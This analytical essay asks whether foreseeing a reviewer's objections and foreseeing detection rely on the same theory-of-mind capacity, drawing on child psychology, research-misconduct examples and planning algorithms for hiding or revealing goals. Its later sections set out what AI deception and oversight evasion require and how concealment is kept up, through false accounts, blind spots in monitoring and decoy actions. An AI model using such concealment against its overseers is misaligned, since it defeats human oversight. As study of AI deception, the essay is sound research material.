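# Anticipating objections and anticipating detection

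## What the two kinds of anticipation are

Anticipating an objection means working out in advance what another person would doubt or dispute, in order to answer it. Anticipating detection means working out what they would notice or infer, in order to prevent it. Both use theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, wants and intentions to others and use these to predict what they will do. Psychologists have studied this ability since the late 1970s, first in chimpanzees and then mostly in children. It is less clear whether being able to foresee objections is enough to foresee detection, or whether concealment requires something more.

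Suppose a researcher runs an experiment with 200 participants and drops 12 of them before the analysis. She expects the journal's reviewer to ask whether dropping them produced the result. She can report the analysis both with and without the 12. Or she can leave the exclusions out of the paper, because the reviewer will see only a summary table of 188 people and can't tell from it that there were once 200. Both choices start from the same prediction about what the reviewer would question.

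A reviewer would have good reason to wonder about excluded data. *Questionable research practices in ecology and evolution* (2018), a survey of scientists, asked about ten doubtful habits, including deciding to exclude data points after checking how this affects statistical significance. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) proposed that authors who drop observations should have to report the results with those observations included, and that reviewers should ask for evidence that a finding does not depend on arbitrary choices. They also wrote up one experiment twice to show how little a reviewer can ask about what a paper leaves out. In the short version, which met the reporting standards of the day, 20 students listened to one of two songs, and those who heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by their dates of birth,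 than those who heard the other song, a statistically significant difference. The full version includes 34 students, a third song, and a long list of further questions, and it discloses that the effect disappears without an adjustment for the age of the students' fathers.

AI systems that do research and submit it for checking face the same choice as this researcher. Their developers want them to foresee a reviewer's doubts, as a good colleague would. If concealment requires nothing beyond that ability, developers cannot have the useful ability without the dangerous one, and safety has to depend on the system's aims and on what its overseers can see. If concealment requires something more, developers can test for that.

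### Beliefs, ignorance and beliefs about beliefs

Most uses of theory of mind are mundane. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a woman searching through her purse. An onlooker supposes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she thinks it is in there. To test whether a child reasons about what people think, psychologists need a case in which someone's belief is false, which the false-belief task provides. Jill puts a toy in a drawer and leaves, and someone moves it to a cupboard. Psychologists then ask the child where Jill will look when she comes back. Younger children consistently answer "the cupboard", where the toy is, while older ones say "the drawer". Children everywhere make this change, typically in the preschool years.

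Knowledge access is the understanding that people know only what they have seen or been told. In one task from Success for Kids with Hearing Loss' *The Theory of Mind Scale* (2014), a child looks inside a plain closed box and finds a toy dog. The child then meets Polly, a toy girl who has never seen inside the box, and has to say whether Polly knows what is in it. Children in North America and Europe master this before they master false belief. The order of some other steps differs in China, Japan and Singapore, but according to the encyclopedia, children there also understand ignorance before they understand error.

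The researcher needs knowledge access whether she reports the second analysis or leaves it out, because her reason in both cases is that the reviewer would not otherwise know about it. If she leaves it out and the reviewer concludes that nobody was dropped, the reviewer holds a false belief.

A second-order belief is a belief about somebody else's belief. Suppose Jill's brother moves a toy out of a drawer without noticing that she is watching through the window. He knows where the toy is, but he wrongly thinks Jill believes it is still in the drawer. A reviewer who suspects that a researcher is hiding something also holds a second-order belief, since the suspicion concerns what the researcher knows.

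### Stance and operation

Answering a colleague and hiding something from an auditor differ in stance and in operation. Stance is whether a person's interests align or conflict with the other party's. Operation is whether the person acts to inform the other party or to withhold something. All four combinations of stance and operation occur.

| | Reveal | Conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Answering a colleague's objection | Planning a surprise party; keeping the assessors in a medical trial from learning who got the drug |
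| Adversarial | Disclosing a fact to beat an opponent | Hiding a fault from an auditor |

The trial assessors are the clearest case of friendly concealment, because they want the trial's organisers to withhold information from them. Hostile disclosure is common too. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long describe rival states that have to choose between signalling a secret military capability for political advantage and hiding it so that it stays effective in a war. States are more likely to disclose a capability when it is doubtful that the adversary could find a countermeasure. Even the researcher's second analysis could belong in either row of the table, because she may add it to help the reviewer judge her work or to disarm a reviewer she regards as an enemy.

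A little algebra shows why the distinction matters for evidence. Let *m* be the average score, on some measure of success, of people who reveal something to a partner. Let *a* be the change that an adversarial stance brings, *b* the change that concealing brings, and *c* whatever further change appears only when the two come together. The four cells of the table then have these averages:

- cooperative, reveal: *m*
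- cooperative, conceal: *m + b*
- adversarial, reveal: *m + a*
- adversarial, conceal: *m + a + b + c*

A study that compares only the first of these with the last measures the sum *a + b + c* and cannot separate the three unknowns. It may find a large difference that comes entirely from rivalry, or no difference because concealment makes the task harder while rivalry makes people try harder. *Cooperation and Deception Recruit Different Subsets of the Theory-of-Mind Network* (Lissek, Peters and colleagues, 2008) changed stance and operation together in this way when it compared brain activity for cartoons of cooperation and of deception.

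Tsoi, Hamlin and colleagues (2021) improved on this in *A Cooperation Advantage for Theory of Mind in Children and Adults* by keeping the operation the same and changing the stance. Each of 120 four-year-olds hid stickers in one of two cups and then pointed to a cup. An experimenter always guessed that cup, so the child could win only by pointing to the empty one. In the competitive game, a child who won kept the single sticker. In the cooperative game, there were two stickers, and a win gave one each to the child and the experimenter, so misleading the experimenter benefited both of them. The younger four-year-olds won more often when they cooperated, while the older ones did equally well in both games. In the notation above, the experiment measured *a + c*, which was negative for the younger children.

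### Four hypotheses

Suppose the researcher is good at foreseeing objections. What follows about her talent for concealment depends on how the two abilities relate.

The two kinds of anticipation may be one capacity with two uses. *The social brain*, a review article, takes this view, arguing that people avoid telling others what they think the others already know, and that people who want to deceive take advantage of what others do not know, so in both cases it helps to know what others believe. Early evidence comes from the 1983 study in which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief test (PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reprints the abstract). Children had to say where a character would look for an object that had moved in his absence, and then where he would send a friend he wanted to inform and an antagonist he wanted to deceive. A character who is wrong about the location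 will send his friend to the wrong place and his antagonist, by accident, to the right one. Children who had understood the character's mistake got both answers right 85% of the time. They evidently used one represented belief for both purposes, although they were predicting a character's moves and had nothing of their own to hide. Another group had to work out from a conflict between two characters that one of them was lying. Children of four to five succeeded only 28% of the time and those of five to six 94%, so spotting a deceptive plan may take something beyond tracking a belief, or it may just be harder.

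Under the next hypothesis, a shared core with extras for concealment, the researcher would use the same observer model (her picture of what the reviewer sees, believes and will infer) for both tasks. To hide the exclusions, she would also need other abilities, such as keeping track of what the reviewer cannot see and holding back a truthful answer when asked.

Each kind of anticipation may also require abilities that the other doesn't. Infants of 14 to 18 months will return an object that an adult has dropped, long before they can pass a false-belief test. Roessler and Perner (2015), in *Pro-social cognition*, suggest that toddlers do this by understanding reasons. On their account, a child can understand that Max takes an umbrella because getting wet is unpleasant and an umbrella prevents it, without any idea of what Max believes. A scientist's reply to a reviewer is very different from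 a toddler's helping, but an objection is also a reason. To answer it well, the researcher has to ask whether the 12 missing participants really undermine her result, whereas to hide them she only needs to know what the reviewer would notice.

Finally, the two kinds of anticipation could be separate capacities, one for working with colleagues and one for getting past people. Psychologists divide theory of mind into systems, but not necessarily along this line. In *Do Humans Have Two Systems to Track Beliefs and Belief-like States?*, Apperly and Butterfill (2009) propose a fast, inflexible system and a slower, flexible one. They expect theory of mind to guide both competition and cooperation.

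### What dissociations can show

To choose between hypotheses of this kind, psychologists look for dissociations. In a one-way dissociation, performance is impaired on one task but not on another. A double dissociation adds a second person, or a second experimental condition, with the reverse pattern. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) illustrates the force of such evidence with two patients. After brain surgery, HM could still repeat six digits forwards and five backwards, but he could not commit new events to long-term memory. The leading model of the 1960s could explain this. It held that material reaches the long-term store through the short-term one, so long-term memory needs everything short-term memory needs and more, and HM could have lost only what long-term memory needs in addition. After a head injury, KF could recall only the first of two digits, yet he learned new material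 normally. The psychologist Tim Shallice said, when he first heard of the case, that it was theoretically impossible, since on that model such a severe short-term impairment should have disrupted long-term learning too.

The hypothesis that concealment requires extra abilities, beyond those needed to foresee objections, makes the same kind of prediction. It predicts that many people foresee objections well but conceal badly, and that nobody is good at foreseeing detection but very bad at foreseeing objections. A single well-documented person of the second kind would be a counterexample, as KF was.

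| Hypothesis | Can some answer objections but not conceal? | Can some conceal but not answer objections? | What happens if the observer model is poor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One capacity, two uses | No, if difficulty and motive are equal | No, on the same condition | Both tasks suffer |
| Shared core, extras for concealment | Yes | No | Both tasks suffer |
| Shared core, extras on both sides | Yes | Yes | Both tasks suffer |
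| Two separate capacities | Yes | Yes | Only the task that uses that model suffers |

The condition about difficulty and motive in the top row is hard to meet. An honest researcher may never hide an exclusion, but that does not mean she could not. Failing a test also does not prove that the ability is missing. Bloom and German (2000) point out that the false-belief task is difficult even for a child who understands that beliefs can be false, because the child also has to follow what two characters do. The systematic review *Competition in Early Childhood* (2026) describes three-year-olds who could represent competing desires but did not consistently use that understanding when they made competitive choices.

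A one-way gap, in which people do well at one task but worse at another, can arise just because the second task is harder. If a brain-injured patient can read common words but not rare ones, we need not assume a separate system for rare words, because rare words are harder to read. Davies, following Shallice, calls such a gap a resource artefact. Likewise, if most people are worse at hiding exclusions than at explaining them, hiding may just be harder.

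Gaps in both directions can also wrongly suggest two separate abilities. If one ability serves both tasks, concealment might survive mild impairment but collapse under severe impairment, while answering objections declines steadily. Ann, who is mildly impaired, might then score 90 for concealment and 70 for answering objections, and Ben, who is severely impaired, might score 20 and 40. Ann does better at concealment than at answering objections and Ben does the reverse, but they differ only in how much of the shared ability they have left. A single ability could not, however, make Ann beat Ben at concealment while Ben beats Ann at answering objections.

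*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives the proof for two experimental conditions, and the proof also applies to two people if the same rules link ability to score for both. Suppose one ability of strength *p* determines both scores, *C = f(p)* and *D = g(p)*, where neither *f* nor *g* ever falls as *p* rises. If Ann has the higher *C* and Ben has the higher *D*, each must have a higher *p* than the other, which is impossible.

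The proof rules out only a single quantity driving both scores, and the second quantity might be willingness. Rivalry could make people more willing to hide things and less willing to explain them, which would produce a perfect cross-over even among people with the same theory of mind. Experimenters therefore have to measure motive or hold it constant.

A double dissociation, in which one person can do only the first of two tasks and another can do only the second, could mean that the tasks depend on separate capacities, or that they share almost all their machinery and each needs something extra. *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (Chater, 2003) illustrates the second possibility with food allergies. One person is allergic to prawns but eats peanuts, another is allergic to peanuts but eats prawns, and both digest their food with the same system apart from some small chemical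 detail. Chater extends the warning to brain imaging, where different spots of activity for two tasks may reflect a few special components or merely a different degree of use.

Looking at how people fail is a more promising way to tell them apart. Apperly and Butterfill recommend looking for "signature limits", the oddly specific points at which a system breaks down. Infants of 14 months who see three objects go into a box tend to search it three times, but after seeing four go in they tend to search only once. When an experimenter hurries or distracts adults so that they cannot count, they show much the same limit of three or four, which suggests that they still have the infants' system. If people had trouble with the same peculiar kinds of belief when they anticipated objections and when they anticipated detection, a shared core would be the natural explanation, unless ordinary limits of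 memory and attention accounted for the pattern.

The researcher might not be anticipating detection at all, because she could leave out the 12 participants without thinking about the reviewer. Simmons and colleagues attribute such choices, including their own, more to a self-serving reading of ambiguous situations than to a wish to deceive. Researchers convince themselves that the most publishable decision was also the right one. Her omission counts as anticipation of detection only if it depends on what she expects the reviewer to see. Suppose she learns before submitting that the reviewer will also get the raw data. If she then adds the second analysis, she was probably relying on the reviewer not seeing the data. If she submits the paper unchanged, she may never have considered what the reviewer would see.

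## What each task requires, component by component

Suppose the researcher does think about the reviewer before deciding what to do about the 12 people she dropped. He will read a paper with a summary table of 188 participants, and he may ask questions. The table below lists what she needs if she reports the analysis both with and without the 12, and what she needs if she keeps quiet about them.

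| Component | To report the second analysis | To leave the exclusions out |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's current beliefs | He assumes that everyone who took part is in the table | The same |
| What reaches him | The paper, which would not otherwise mention the 12 | The paper, and every other route by which he could hear of the 12 |
| What he will infer | That exclusions, once he hears of them, may have produced the result | That odd numbers in the table may mean somebody is missing |
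| What he counts as a good reason | Her answer has to meet his standards | Matters only if he asks |
| A real answer | She has to run the analysis, and it may go against her | Unnecessary |
| Innocent baseline | Matters only if he already distrusts her | She has to know how a paper with no exclusions would look |
| Consistency across later answers | She can check her records | She also has to remember what she has told people |
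| Inhibitory control | Little | She has to hold back the truth if he asks |
| His possible suspicion | Useful to foresee | Essential to foresee |
| His looking for more evidence | Does her no harm | May expose her |

Both tasks require the author to predict what a reader will infer. If a paper reports 97 people in one group and 91 in the other, a reader may guess that the author recruited two groups of 100 and lost some of them. An honest author who foresees this explains the gap, while a dishonest one hides it by reporting only the total.

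### Knowing what the reader cannot see

An honest researcher has to keep track of what an observer cannot see, much as a burglar does when he studies where the cameras point. She reports the second analysis only because she realises that the reviewer would not otherwise know about the 12.

It is easy to lose track of what a reader doesn't know. Apperly and Butterfill review evidence that adults lean towards their own perspective when they interpret what speakers mean and predict what others believe, and that overcoming this takes effort. A researcher who has worked with her exclusions for months may forget that nobody else has heard of them and leave them out of her paper. The reviewer then receives the same paper he would have received from someone who was hiding them. The number of things people leave out is therefore a poor measure of their skill at concealment, since an omission can come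 from losing track of what the reviewer can't see or from tracking it very well.

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) adapts a conversation from the philosopher Paul Grice that shows how much an open persuader depends on the same skill. Andy remarks that their friend Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend. Barbara thinks he does, but she expects Andy to disagree if she says so, so she mentions instead that Steve has been visiting New York a lot. This may work if Andy hasn't noticed the visits or isn't thinking of them. In another version, Andy mentions the visits himself but doesn't see the connection, so Barbara has to point out that a girlfriend would explain them. Although she is hiding nothing from Andy, she has to know whether he is missing the fact or the connection to choose the right reply.

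People may track what others can't see even when they have no use for the information. Apperly and Butterfill describe an experiment in which adults judged how many objects they could see in a scene that also contained a computer-generated figure. The adults were slower when the figure could see fewer objects than they could. The delay persisted in a second experiment, in which participants judged only their own view for a block of 52 trials. But the figure may merely have drawn their attention to one side of the scene, in which case the delay wouldn't show that they tracked what it could see.

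The honest and the dishonest researcher use the same skill, but the dishonest one needs a more complete picture of the reviewer's blind spots. The reviewer could learn of the 12 through the study's public registration, a student's thesis, a co-author's talk, the payment records or the raw data. If the dishonest researcher judges each of these five routes correctly nine times out of ten, and her errors are independent, she gets all five right only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the time. One mistake may be enough to expose her. An honest author who is equally good at spotting gaps in her reader's knowledge, and has five to fill, will usually fill four or five of them, and the reader can ask about any she misses.

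### Ignorance, false belief and absence

Leaving the reviewer ignorant of the 12 is different from getting him to believe something false about them. In *Knowledge before Belief*, Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues argue that the ability to work out what others know is more basic than the ability to work out what they believe, and does not depend on it. They use "knowledge" in roughly its ordinary sense. One can know only what is true, and a belief that is true by luck does not count. Knowledge can come through any of the senses or by inference, and others can know things that one does not.

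Phillips and colleagues draw part of their evidence from other primates. They find no evidence that monkeys represent beliefs, though rhesus monkeys will steal food from a person who can't see it or can't hear them coming. In one experiment, chimpanzees competing for food were more likely to go for the better piece when their rival had not seen where it ended up. It made no difference whether the rival was wrong about where the food was or just didn't know what had happened to it.

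If this is right, a bare omission and an honest disclosure both depend on the very basic ability to work out what someone else knows. Phillips and colleagues suggest that this ability arose for learning from others. Suppose a ball is in one of two boxes and you don't know which. If you realise that someone else knows, you can ask her, even though you can't predict where she will look. On this view, a concealer keeps someone uninformed by using an ability that serves to find out who can inform whom. That fits the hypothesis of one capacity with two uses, though we can't tell from an ability's origin what else a particular use of it requires.

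Their account also shows that tracking the reviewer's ignorance is not always enough. Nobody can know a falsehood, so the researcher cannot predict how the reviewer will act on a false belief by considering only what he knows. If he comes to believe, falsely, that she recruited exactly 188 people, he may ask how she arrived at such an odd number. To foresee that question, she has to represent his false belief and reason from it. Withholding a fact therefore requires different reasoning from maintaining a false account, though both are concealment. *Knowledge before belief ascription? Yes and no*, a commentary on their paper, accepts that some way of tracking others' relation to the facts comes before belief ascription, but questions whether it amounts to a full understanding of knowledge. This matters little for the researcher's case, because even the weaker ability might let her notice that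 the reviewer has missed something.

Apperly and Butterfill instead sketch how their fast system could track beliefs without representing them as such. A creature *encounters* an object when the object is within a certain region around the creature, and *registers* the object at a location if it last encountered the object there. A bird that tracked only these relations could keep its food out of a rival's view, or move food that a rival had already seen. Scrub-jays behave much like this. When a competitor is watching, they prefer to store food in places that are distant, dark or out of view, and they often move it again, but they do neither when the onlooker is their partner.

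Registration links an individual to an object and a place, so it cannot capture a belief that something is absent, such as the reviewer's belief that nobody is missing from the table. On this theory, the researcher therefore has to use the slow and flexible system whichever choice she makes, and that system draws on memory and self-control. Only practice could make the task quicker. Apperly and Butterfill suggest that a fencer who once had to work out what an opponent believed may learn to feint directly in response to the opponent's movements. A habitual concealer might likewise learn to respond directly to an auditor's questions.

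The fast system thus handles simple beliefs and the slow system handles complex ones, and concealment can involve either kind. If an experiment compares keeping a toy out of someone's line of sight with answering someone's argument, the hiding task may need only the fast system, while the answering task will need the slow one. Any difference in performance could then come from the complexity of the beliefs.

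### Objections to the claim and doubts about the author

On the reader's side, Sperber and colleagues hold that people have a set of mechanisms, which they call epistemic vigilance, for guarding against misinformation from others. They compare it to walking down a busy street, where people lightly monitor everyone else's path and pay closer attention when someone looks absent-minded or aggressive. Readers can be vigilant about the source of a claim, who may be incompetent or dishonest, or about its content, which may not fit what they already believe.

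This distinction fits objections and detection quite well. A reviewer who asks whether the result survives without the exclusions is questioning a claim, while one who asks why they were never mentioned is questioning the writer. Sperber and colleagues think the two questions involve different processes. To understand a claim, a reader automatically brings some related beliefs to mind, and in doing so notices contradictions with them. To suspect deception, he has to entertain a more complicated thought, such as "she believes it is false but wants me to believe it is true".

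That is a good reason to expect the two kinds of anticipation to differ, because the author is predicting two different processes in the reader's mind. But she may not need two different abilities to predict them, just as a chess player doesn't need separate abilities to foresee an opponent's attacks and defences. The two processes also affect each other. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is only 22. You know that medical training takes many years, so you have to give up either your belief about Gil or some of your trust in Lucy. A reviewer who finds that a paper's numbers are inconsistent faces a similar choice. An unanswered objection can turn into suspicion of the author, so an author who is hiding something has to foresee ordinary objections too.

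Answering an objection requires two things that staying silent does not. First, the researcher has to model what the reviewer accepts as a good reason. He may be satisfied if she set the rule for dropping people before she saw any data, or he may want the analysis both with and without them, whatever the rule was. Second, she has to have an answer. If the effect disappears when she puts the 12 dropped people back, understanding the reviewer won't give her one, because whether the effect holds up is a statistical question.

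Someone hiding the exclusions can do without both until the reviewer asks a question. If he asks why the groups are unequal, she needs an explanation he would accept, so his standards of reasoning matter as much to her as to an honest author. But her explanation only has to satisfy him, whereas an honest author's has to be correct. As Sperber and colleagues point out, a communicator who cares only about her own aims should say whatever is most likely to have the effect she wants, whether or not it is true. Being able to model other people's standards therefore doesn't guarantee that someone won't deceive them.

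Honest people can foresee detection too. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, argues that hearers' vigilance largely explains speakers' honesty. The researcher may report the second analysis because she expects that the reviewer would otherwise find out about it. She has anticipated detection as carefully as any deceiver, and it has led her to disclose. So finding that a person or an AI system has thought about being caught does not by itself show that they are hiding anything.

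### Keeping something hidden

The innocent baseline is the paper she would have written if there had only ever been 188 participants. In that paper, the participant numbers would not run up to 200, and the budget would not include payments to 200 people. An honest author rarely has to imagine such a baseline, because she can describe what happened regardless of how it looks. One exception is a blameless researcher who knows that her exclusions look suspicious and words her explanation with that in mind.

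Still, working out the innocent baseline may not require a separate ability. The researcher asks what the reviewer would expect to see from an author with nothing to hide, so she is applying her ordinary model of the reviewer to an imaginary paper. People may often forget this extra step or do it badly, but it seems to use the same model she uses to predict what he will think of the real paper.

Keeping up a false account is more clearly an extra requirement. Suppose she falsely tells the reviewer that she recruited 188 people because the money ran out. She now has to remember both this story and the true one, keep track of who has heard the false one, and make her next paper on the same data agree with it. Every new statement has to fit her earlier ones and anything the reviewer learns elsewhere. He may also know something she has not considered, such as what her grant would pay for. An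 honest author has to be consistent too, but the facts are already consistent and she can look them up. Sperber and colleagues note in a footnote that when a true and a false statement would serve a speaker equally well, the true one may be preferable because it is generally easier to manage.

Memory and planning probably matter more here than keeping a straight face. According to research that Sperber and colleagues review, people are bad at recognising lies from non-verbal behaviour, even with training, and even when the liars are three years old. The reviewer is more likely to catch the researcher by comparing her statements with one another than by watching her body language.

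She needs inhibitory control when he asks her directly whether she dropped anyone and the true answer is the first to come to mind. She needs much less of it to leave something out in writing, since nobody is waiting for a reply. Self-control also helps with tasks other than concealment. Apperly and Butterfill cite evidence that adults who do better on tests of executive function, the mental skills that include inhibitory control, tend to reason better about beliefs in general. A correlation between self-control and successful lying may therefore arise partly because self-control helps people set aside their own point of view, which they also have to do to explain something well.

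The hardest addition may be an observer who investigates. While the reviewer trusts the researcher, he sees only the paper, but if he becomes suspicious he can ask for the raw data. What he can see depends on what he believes about her, so she cannot treat it as fixed. She has to foresee what would make him suspicious, where he would look, and whether trying to stop him, for example by refusing to share the data, would make him look harder. An honest author can ignore most of this, because a search would turn up what she has already told him.

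### Who points out the mistakes

When the researcher answers objections, the reviewer helps by asking any question she failed to foresee, and she replies in the next round. If she is hiding the exclusions and he notices a sign of it that she failed to foresee, he may not tell her. He may instead write privately to the editor or distrust her next paper.

Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?*, propose that the function of reasoning is to devise and evaluate arguments intended to persuade, whereas most accounts treat it as a way for individuals to reach better beliefs and decisions. Their proposal would explain why people so reliably look for reasons on their own side, a habit that is useful for persuading others but a fault when seeking the truth alone. Mercier, in *The Argumentative Theory*, adds that people are biased and lazy when they produce arguments, and more objective and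 demanding when they judge the arguments of others. On this theory, people have come to rely on listeners to object, and a lazy first argument does little harm if the listener will say what is wrong with it.

On this theory, answering objections is close to the purpose of reasoning, but people are rather bad at foreseeing them alone. *Natural born arguers*, a summary of the theory for educators, contrasts biased and lazy solitary reasoning with the good results of group discussion under the right conditions. A person who seems excellent at handling objections may only be good at replying once someone has raised them. To compare anticipating objections fairly with anticipating detection, an experimenter would have to measure what people foresee before they get any response. Sperber and colleagues speculate that people thinking alone often imagine a conversation, and predict that encouraging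 this would improve their reasoning.

If reasoning serves to find arguments that a listener will accept, as the theory holds, it can also find them for a cover story. It is less useful to someone who wants to say nothing, since every argument gives the listener more to check.

Silence also tells a deceiver very little. Imagine that the researcher puts the chance that the reviewer has noticed something wrong at 30%. Suppose that a reviewer who has noticed nothing always stays silent, and one who has noticed hides it half the time. If she hears nothing, the chance that he has noticed becomes

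(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 0.18.

If a cooperative reader keeps quiet about only one problem in ten, the same silence would lower the figure to about 0.04. These numbers are invented, but they show why an author who is open with her readers can learn from a quiet response and a deceiver mostly can't. Over many papers, readers tell the honest author what she failed to foresee, while the deceiver may never find out which of her precautions were necessary.

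This asymmetry has exceptions. Editors sometimes reject papers without giving reasons, and friends may be too polite to object. Some deceivers, on the other hand, get excellent feedback. For example, a student who can run an essay through the university's plagiarism checker before handing it in can revise until the checker finds nothing, and so needs hardly any model of the checker.

Poor feedback makes concealment harder to learn without making it a different ability. To test whether lack of feedback or a missing component explains why people are worse at concealment than at answering objections, researchers could tell them after each attempt at concealment exactly what the observer had noticed. If they then caught up with people who had been answering objections, lack of feedback would explain much of the gap. If they were still behind on tasks of equal difficulty, a missing component would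 be worth looking for.

Concealing something by plain omission, such as leaving 12 people out of a table, seems to use the same capacity as anticipating objections. The researcher needs to know what the reviewer believes, what he can see and what he would conclude from it, and she needs to know all of that to write a good paper. Concealment that has to survive questions and a search requires additional skills, so a person could be very good at answering objections and still fail at it. But these skills are mostly memory, planning, self-control and further reasoning about the same observer, which competent adults use for innocent purposes every day. A lack of them might well explain why a young child can help but not deceive, but it is much less likely to stop an experienced scientist.

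### Published lists of what AI deception requires

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven capabilities relevant to loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control. The seven are agentic capabilities (acting and planning autonomously), deception, theory of mind, situational awareness (using information about itself and its circumstances, for example that it is being tested), oversight evasion, persuasion, and autonomous replication and adaptation. Theory of mind is a single entry, defined as the ability to infer and predict people's beliefs, motives and reasoning. That definition covers everything the researcher needs to know about her reviewer, whichever choice she makes.

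Concealment appears separately in this list, under deception and oversight evasion, but Bengio and colleagues define every entry by a system's observable outputs and their effects. Deception is behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and oversight evasion is behaviour that circumvents or disables monitoring. The separate entries therefore identify what a system can do, but not whether it does so with theory of mind alone or with something more.

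Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, list nine capabilities in three groups:

- perception: self-knowledge, world-modelling, theory of mind and situational awareness
- planning: long-term planning, strategic reasoning and goal-directedness
- performing: persuasion and tool use

Theory of mind is again a single entry, and concealment has no entry of its own. Several components the researcher would need to hide her exclusions appear under the general entries. Chen and colleagues mention consistent false narratives under long-term planning, blind spots in monitoring under situational awareness, and altering logs under tool use.

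*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the shortest list. It lists situational awareness, goal-directed behaviour and theory of mind as requirements for strategic deception. It treats omission as one way a system can mislead, not as a capability.

None of the three lists includes the innocent baseline or the ability to hold back a true answer, which may take a language model much less effort than it takes a child. All three include theory of mind, but none implies that it is enough by itself. Most of the other entries are also things that developers want in an AI system that does research, which has to plan over long periods, pursue a goal, use tools and understand the setting in which it works. If these lists are right, a good AI colleague would already have most of what deception requires, and its developers could not count on a missing capability to keep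 it honest. The lists are weak evidence for this because they come from arguments and examples, not from experiments that removed the capabilities one at a time to see whether deception failed.

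## Formal models in which one observer model serves both aims

Computer scientists who study planning have built several programs that use a single model of an observer for both disclosure and concealment, as the researcher might use her picture of her reviewer. A working program can show that one observer model is enough for both aims, though not how people manage it. Its designers also have to spell out whatever they add for concealment.

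### One belief update, two goal tests

Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, describe a program that plans a robot's actions while an observer watches. The observer knows what the robot can do and which goals it might have, but not which goal it is pursuing. The observer doesn't see the robot's actions, only an observation after each one. An *observation function*, *o = O(a, s′)*, determines the observation from the action *a* and the resulting state of the world *s′*. Several combinations of action and state can produce the same observation, so the observer can stay uncertain.

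In one of their examples, a robot moves toy blocks on a table. Sensors in the table and the gripper reveal whether the robot is lifting, stacking or putting down a block, but not which block.

The program keeps a *belief set*, *B*, of all the states that fit what the observer has seen so far. After each new observation *o*, it replaces *B* with

*B′* = { *s′* : some action *a*, in some state *s* in *B*, leads to *s′*, and *O(a, s′) = o* }

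The program takes every state the observer considers possible, tries every action the robot could take there, and keeps the outcomes that would have produced the latest observation. Suppose blocks X, Y and Z lie side by side, and the robot picks up X and puts it on Y. After the first observation, the belief set has three states, because the robot could be holding any of the blocks. After the second, it has six, because any block could be on either of the others. If the sensors also identified the block in the gripper, there would be only two states after the second observation.

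To hide its goal, the robot needs a plan that achieves the goal and leaves at least *k* of the candidate goals possible in the final belief set. To make its goal clear, the plan must instead leave at most *j* of them possible. If the candidate goals are the six ways of putting one block on another, the plan above passes the hiding test even with *k* = 6 and fails the clarity test for any *j* below 6.

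The search for a plan also differs slightly. The planner ranks unfinished plans by an estimate of how far they still have to go, and it tries those with the lowest totals first. Writing *d* for the estimated distance to a goal or group of goals, the totals are:

- to hide: *d*(true goal) + *d*(decoy goals)
- to be clear: *d*(true goal) + *d*(other goals that may stay open) − *d*(goals to rule out)

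The planner measures the distance to the true goal from the actual state of the world, and the distances to the other goals from the observer's belief set. It therefore favours plans that make the decoys appear within reach to the observer when it is hiding its goal, and plans that make the unwanted goals appear out of reach when it is clarifying its goal. The observation function and the belief update are the same in both cases.

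The two candidates in the researcher's case are that she dropped 12 people and that she dropped nobody. Hiding the exclusions leaves both open (*k* = 2), and disclosing them leaves one (*j* = 1). Either way, she has to work out what the reviewer could conclude from each version of the paper. But Kulkarni and colleagues give their program the observation function, which supplies some of the information that concealment requires in real life. The researcher has to find out for herself whether the reviewer will see the raw data.

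### The cooking robot

Kulkarni and colleagues also ran both kinds of plan on a physical Fetch robot while a person watched. The robot has to put sugar in a cup, and the other candidate goal is to put salt in it. The robot's table has a labelled container of salt and an unlabelled container of sugar, whose contents the person doesn't know. A second table has a labelled container of sugar.

To hide its goal, the robot asks the person to stir, which distracts them, then picks up the unlabelled container and pours. The person learns only that it picked up and poured some ingredient. To make its goal clear, the robot asks the person to pass the sugar, which gets their attention, then picks up the labelled container and pours. This time the person learns that the ingredient was sugar.

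Both plans have three steps and begin by changing what will reach the observer. A teacher who says "watch this" manages attention just as deliberately as someone who uses distraction to conceal something. Kulkarni and colleagues wrote the effect of each request into the robot's list of possible actions, so the robot only had to pick the request that served its aim. The experiment does not measure how well these requests work on people, because the person's attention is only a variable in the plan.

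### Which plans are harder to find

Kulkarni and colleagues tested the planner on 35 problems in three standard domains: Blocksworld, Storage (moving things with a hoist) and Gripper (carrying things between rooms). The table gives the average time the planner took and the average number of observations its plans produced.

| Domain | Seconds to find a hiding plan | Seconds to find a clear plan | Observations, hiding plan | Observations, clear plan |
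|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 32 | 204 | 9.33 | 6.9 |
| Storage | 38 | 14 | 7.83 | 5.27 |
| Gripper | 56 | 383 | 6.88 | 6.75 |

Hiding plans include actions that waste time, so they were longer in every domain, though only barely in Gripper. In one example with four blocks, the robot has to put A on B, which it does in six moves. It then makes six more, picking up blocks, putting them down again and finally stacking C on D. An observer who sees only the kinds of move can't tell whether the last one put C on D or achieved one of the decoy goals, D on C or B on C.

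Clear plans were shorter, but in Blocksworld and Gripper the planner took more than six times as long to find them. Three of the 15 Blocksworld problems and one of the ten Gripper problems had no clear plan. Kulkarni and colleagues explain that it is difficult to inform an observer about one's goals without explicit communication. A robot that could talk could state its goal in one sentence, just as the researcher can write that she excluded 12 participants.

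These numbers don't show that being clear is harder than hiding, because the two targets were not equally strict. With five candidate goals, a hiding plan had to leave all five possible, while a clear plan had to rule out only two. A few slow problems also dominate some of the averages. For hiding in Blocksworld, the mean was 32 seconds and the standard deviation was 82.

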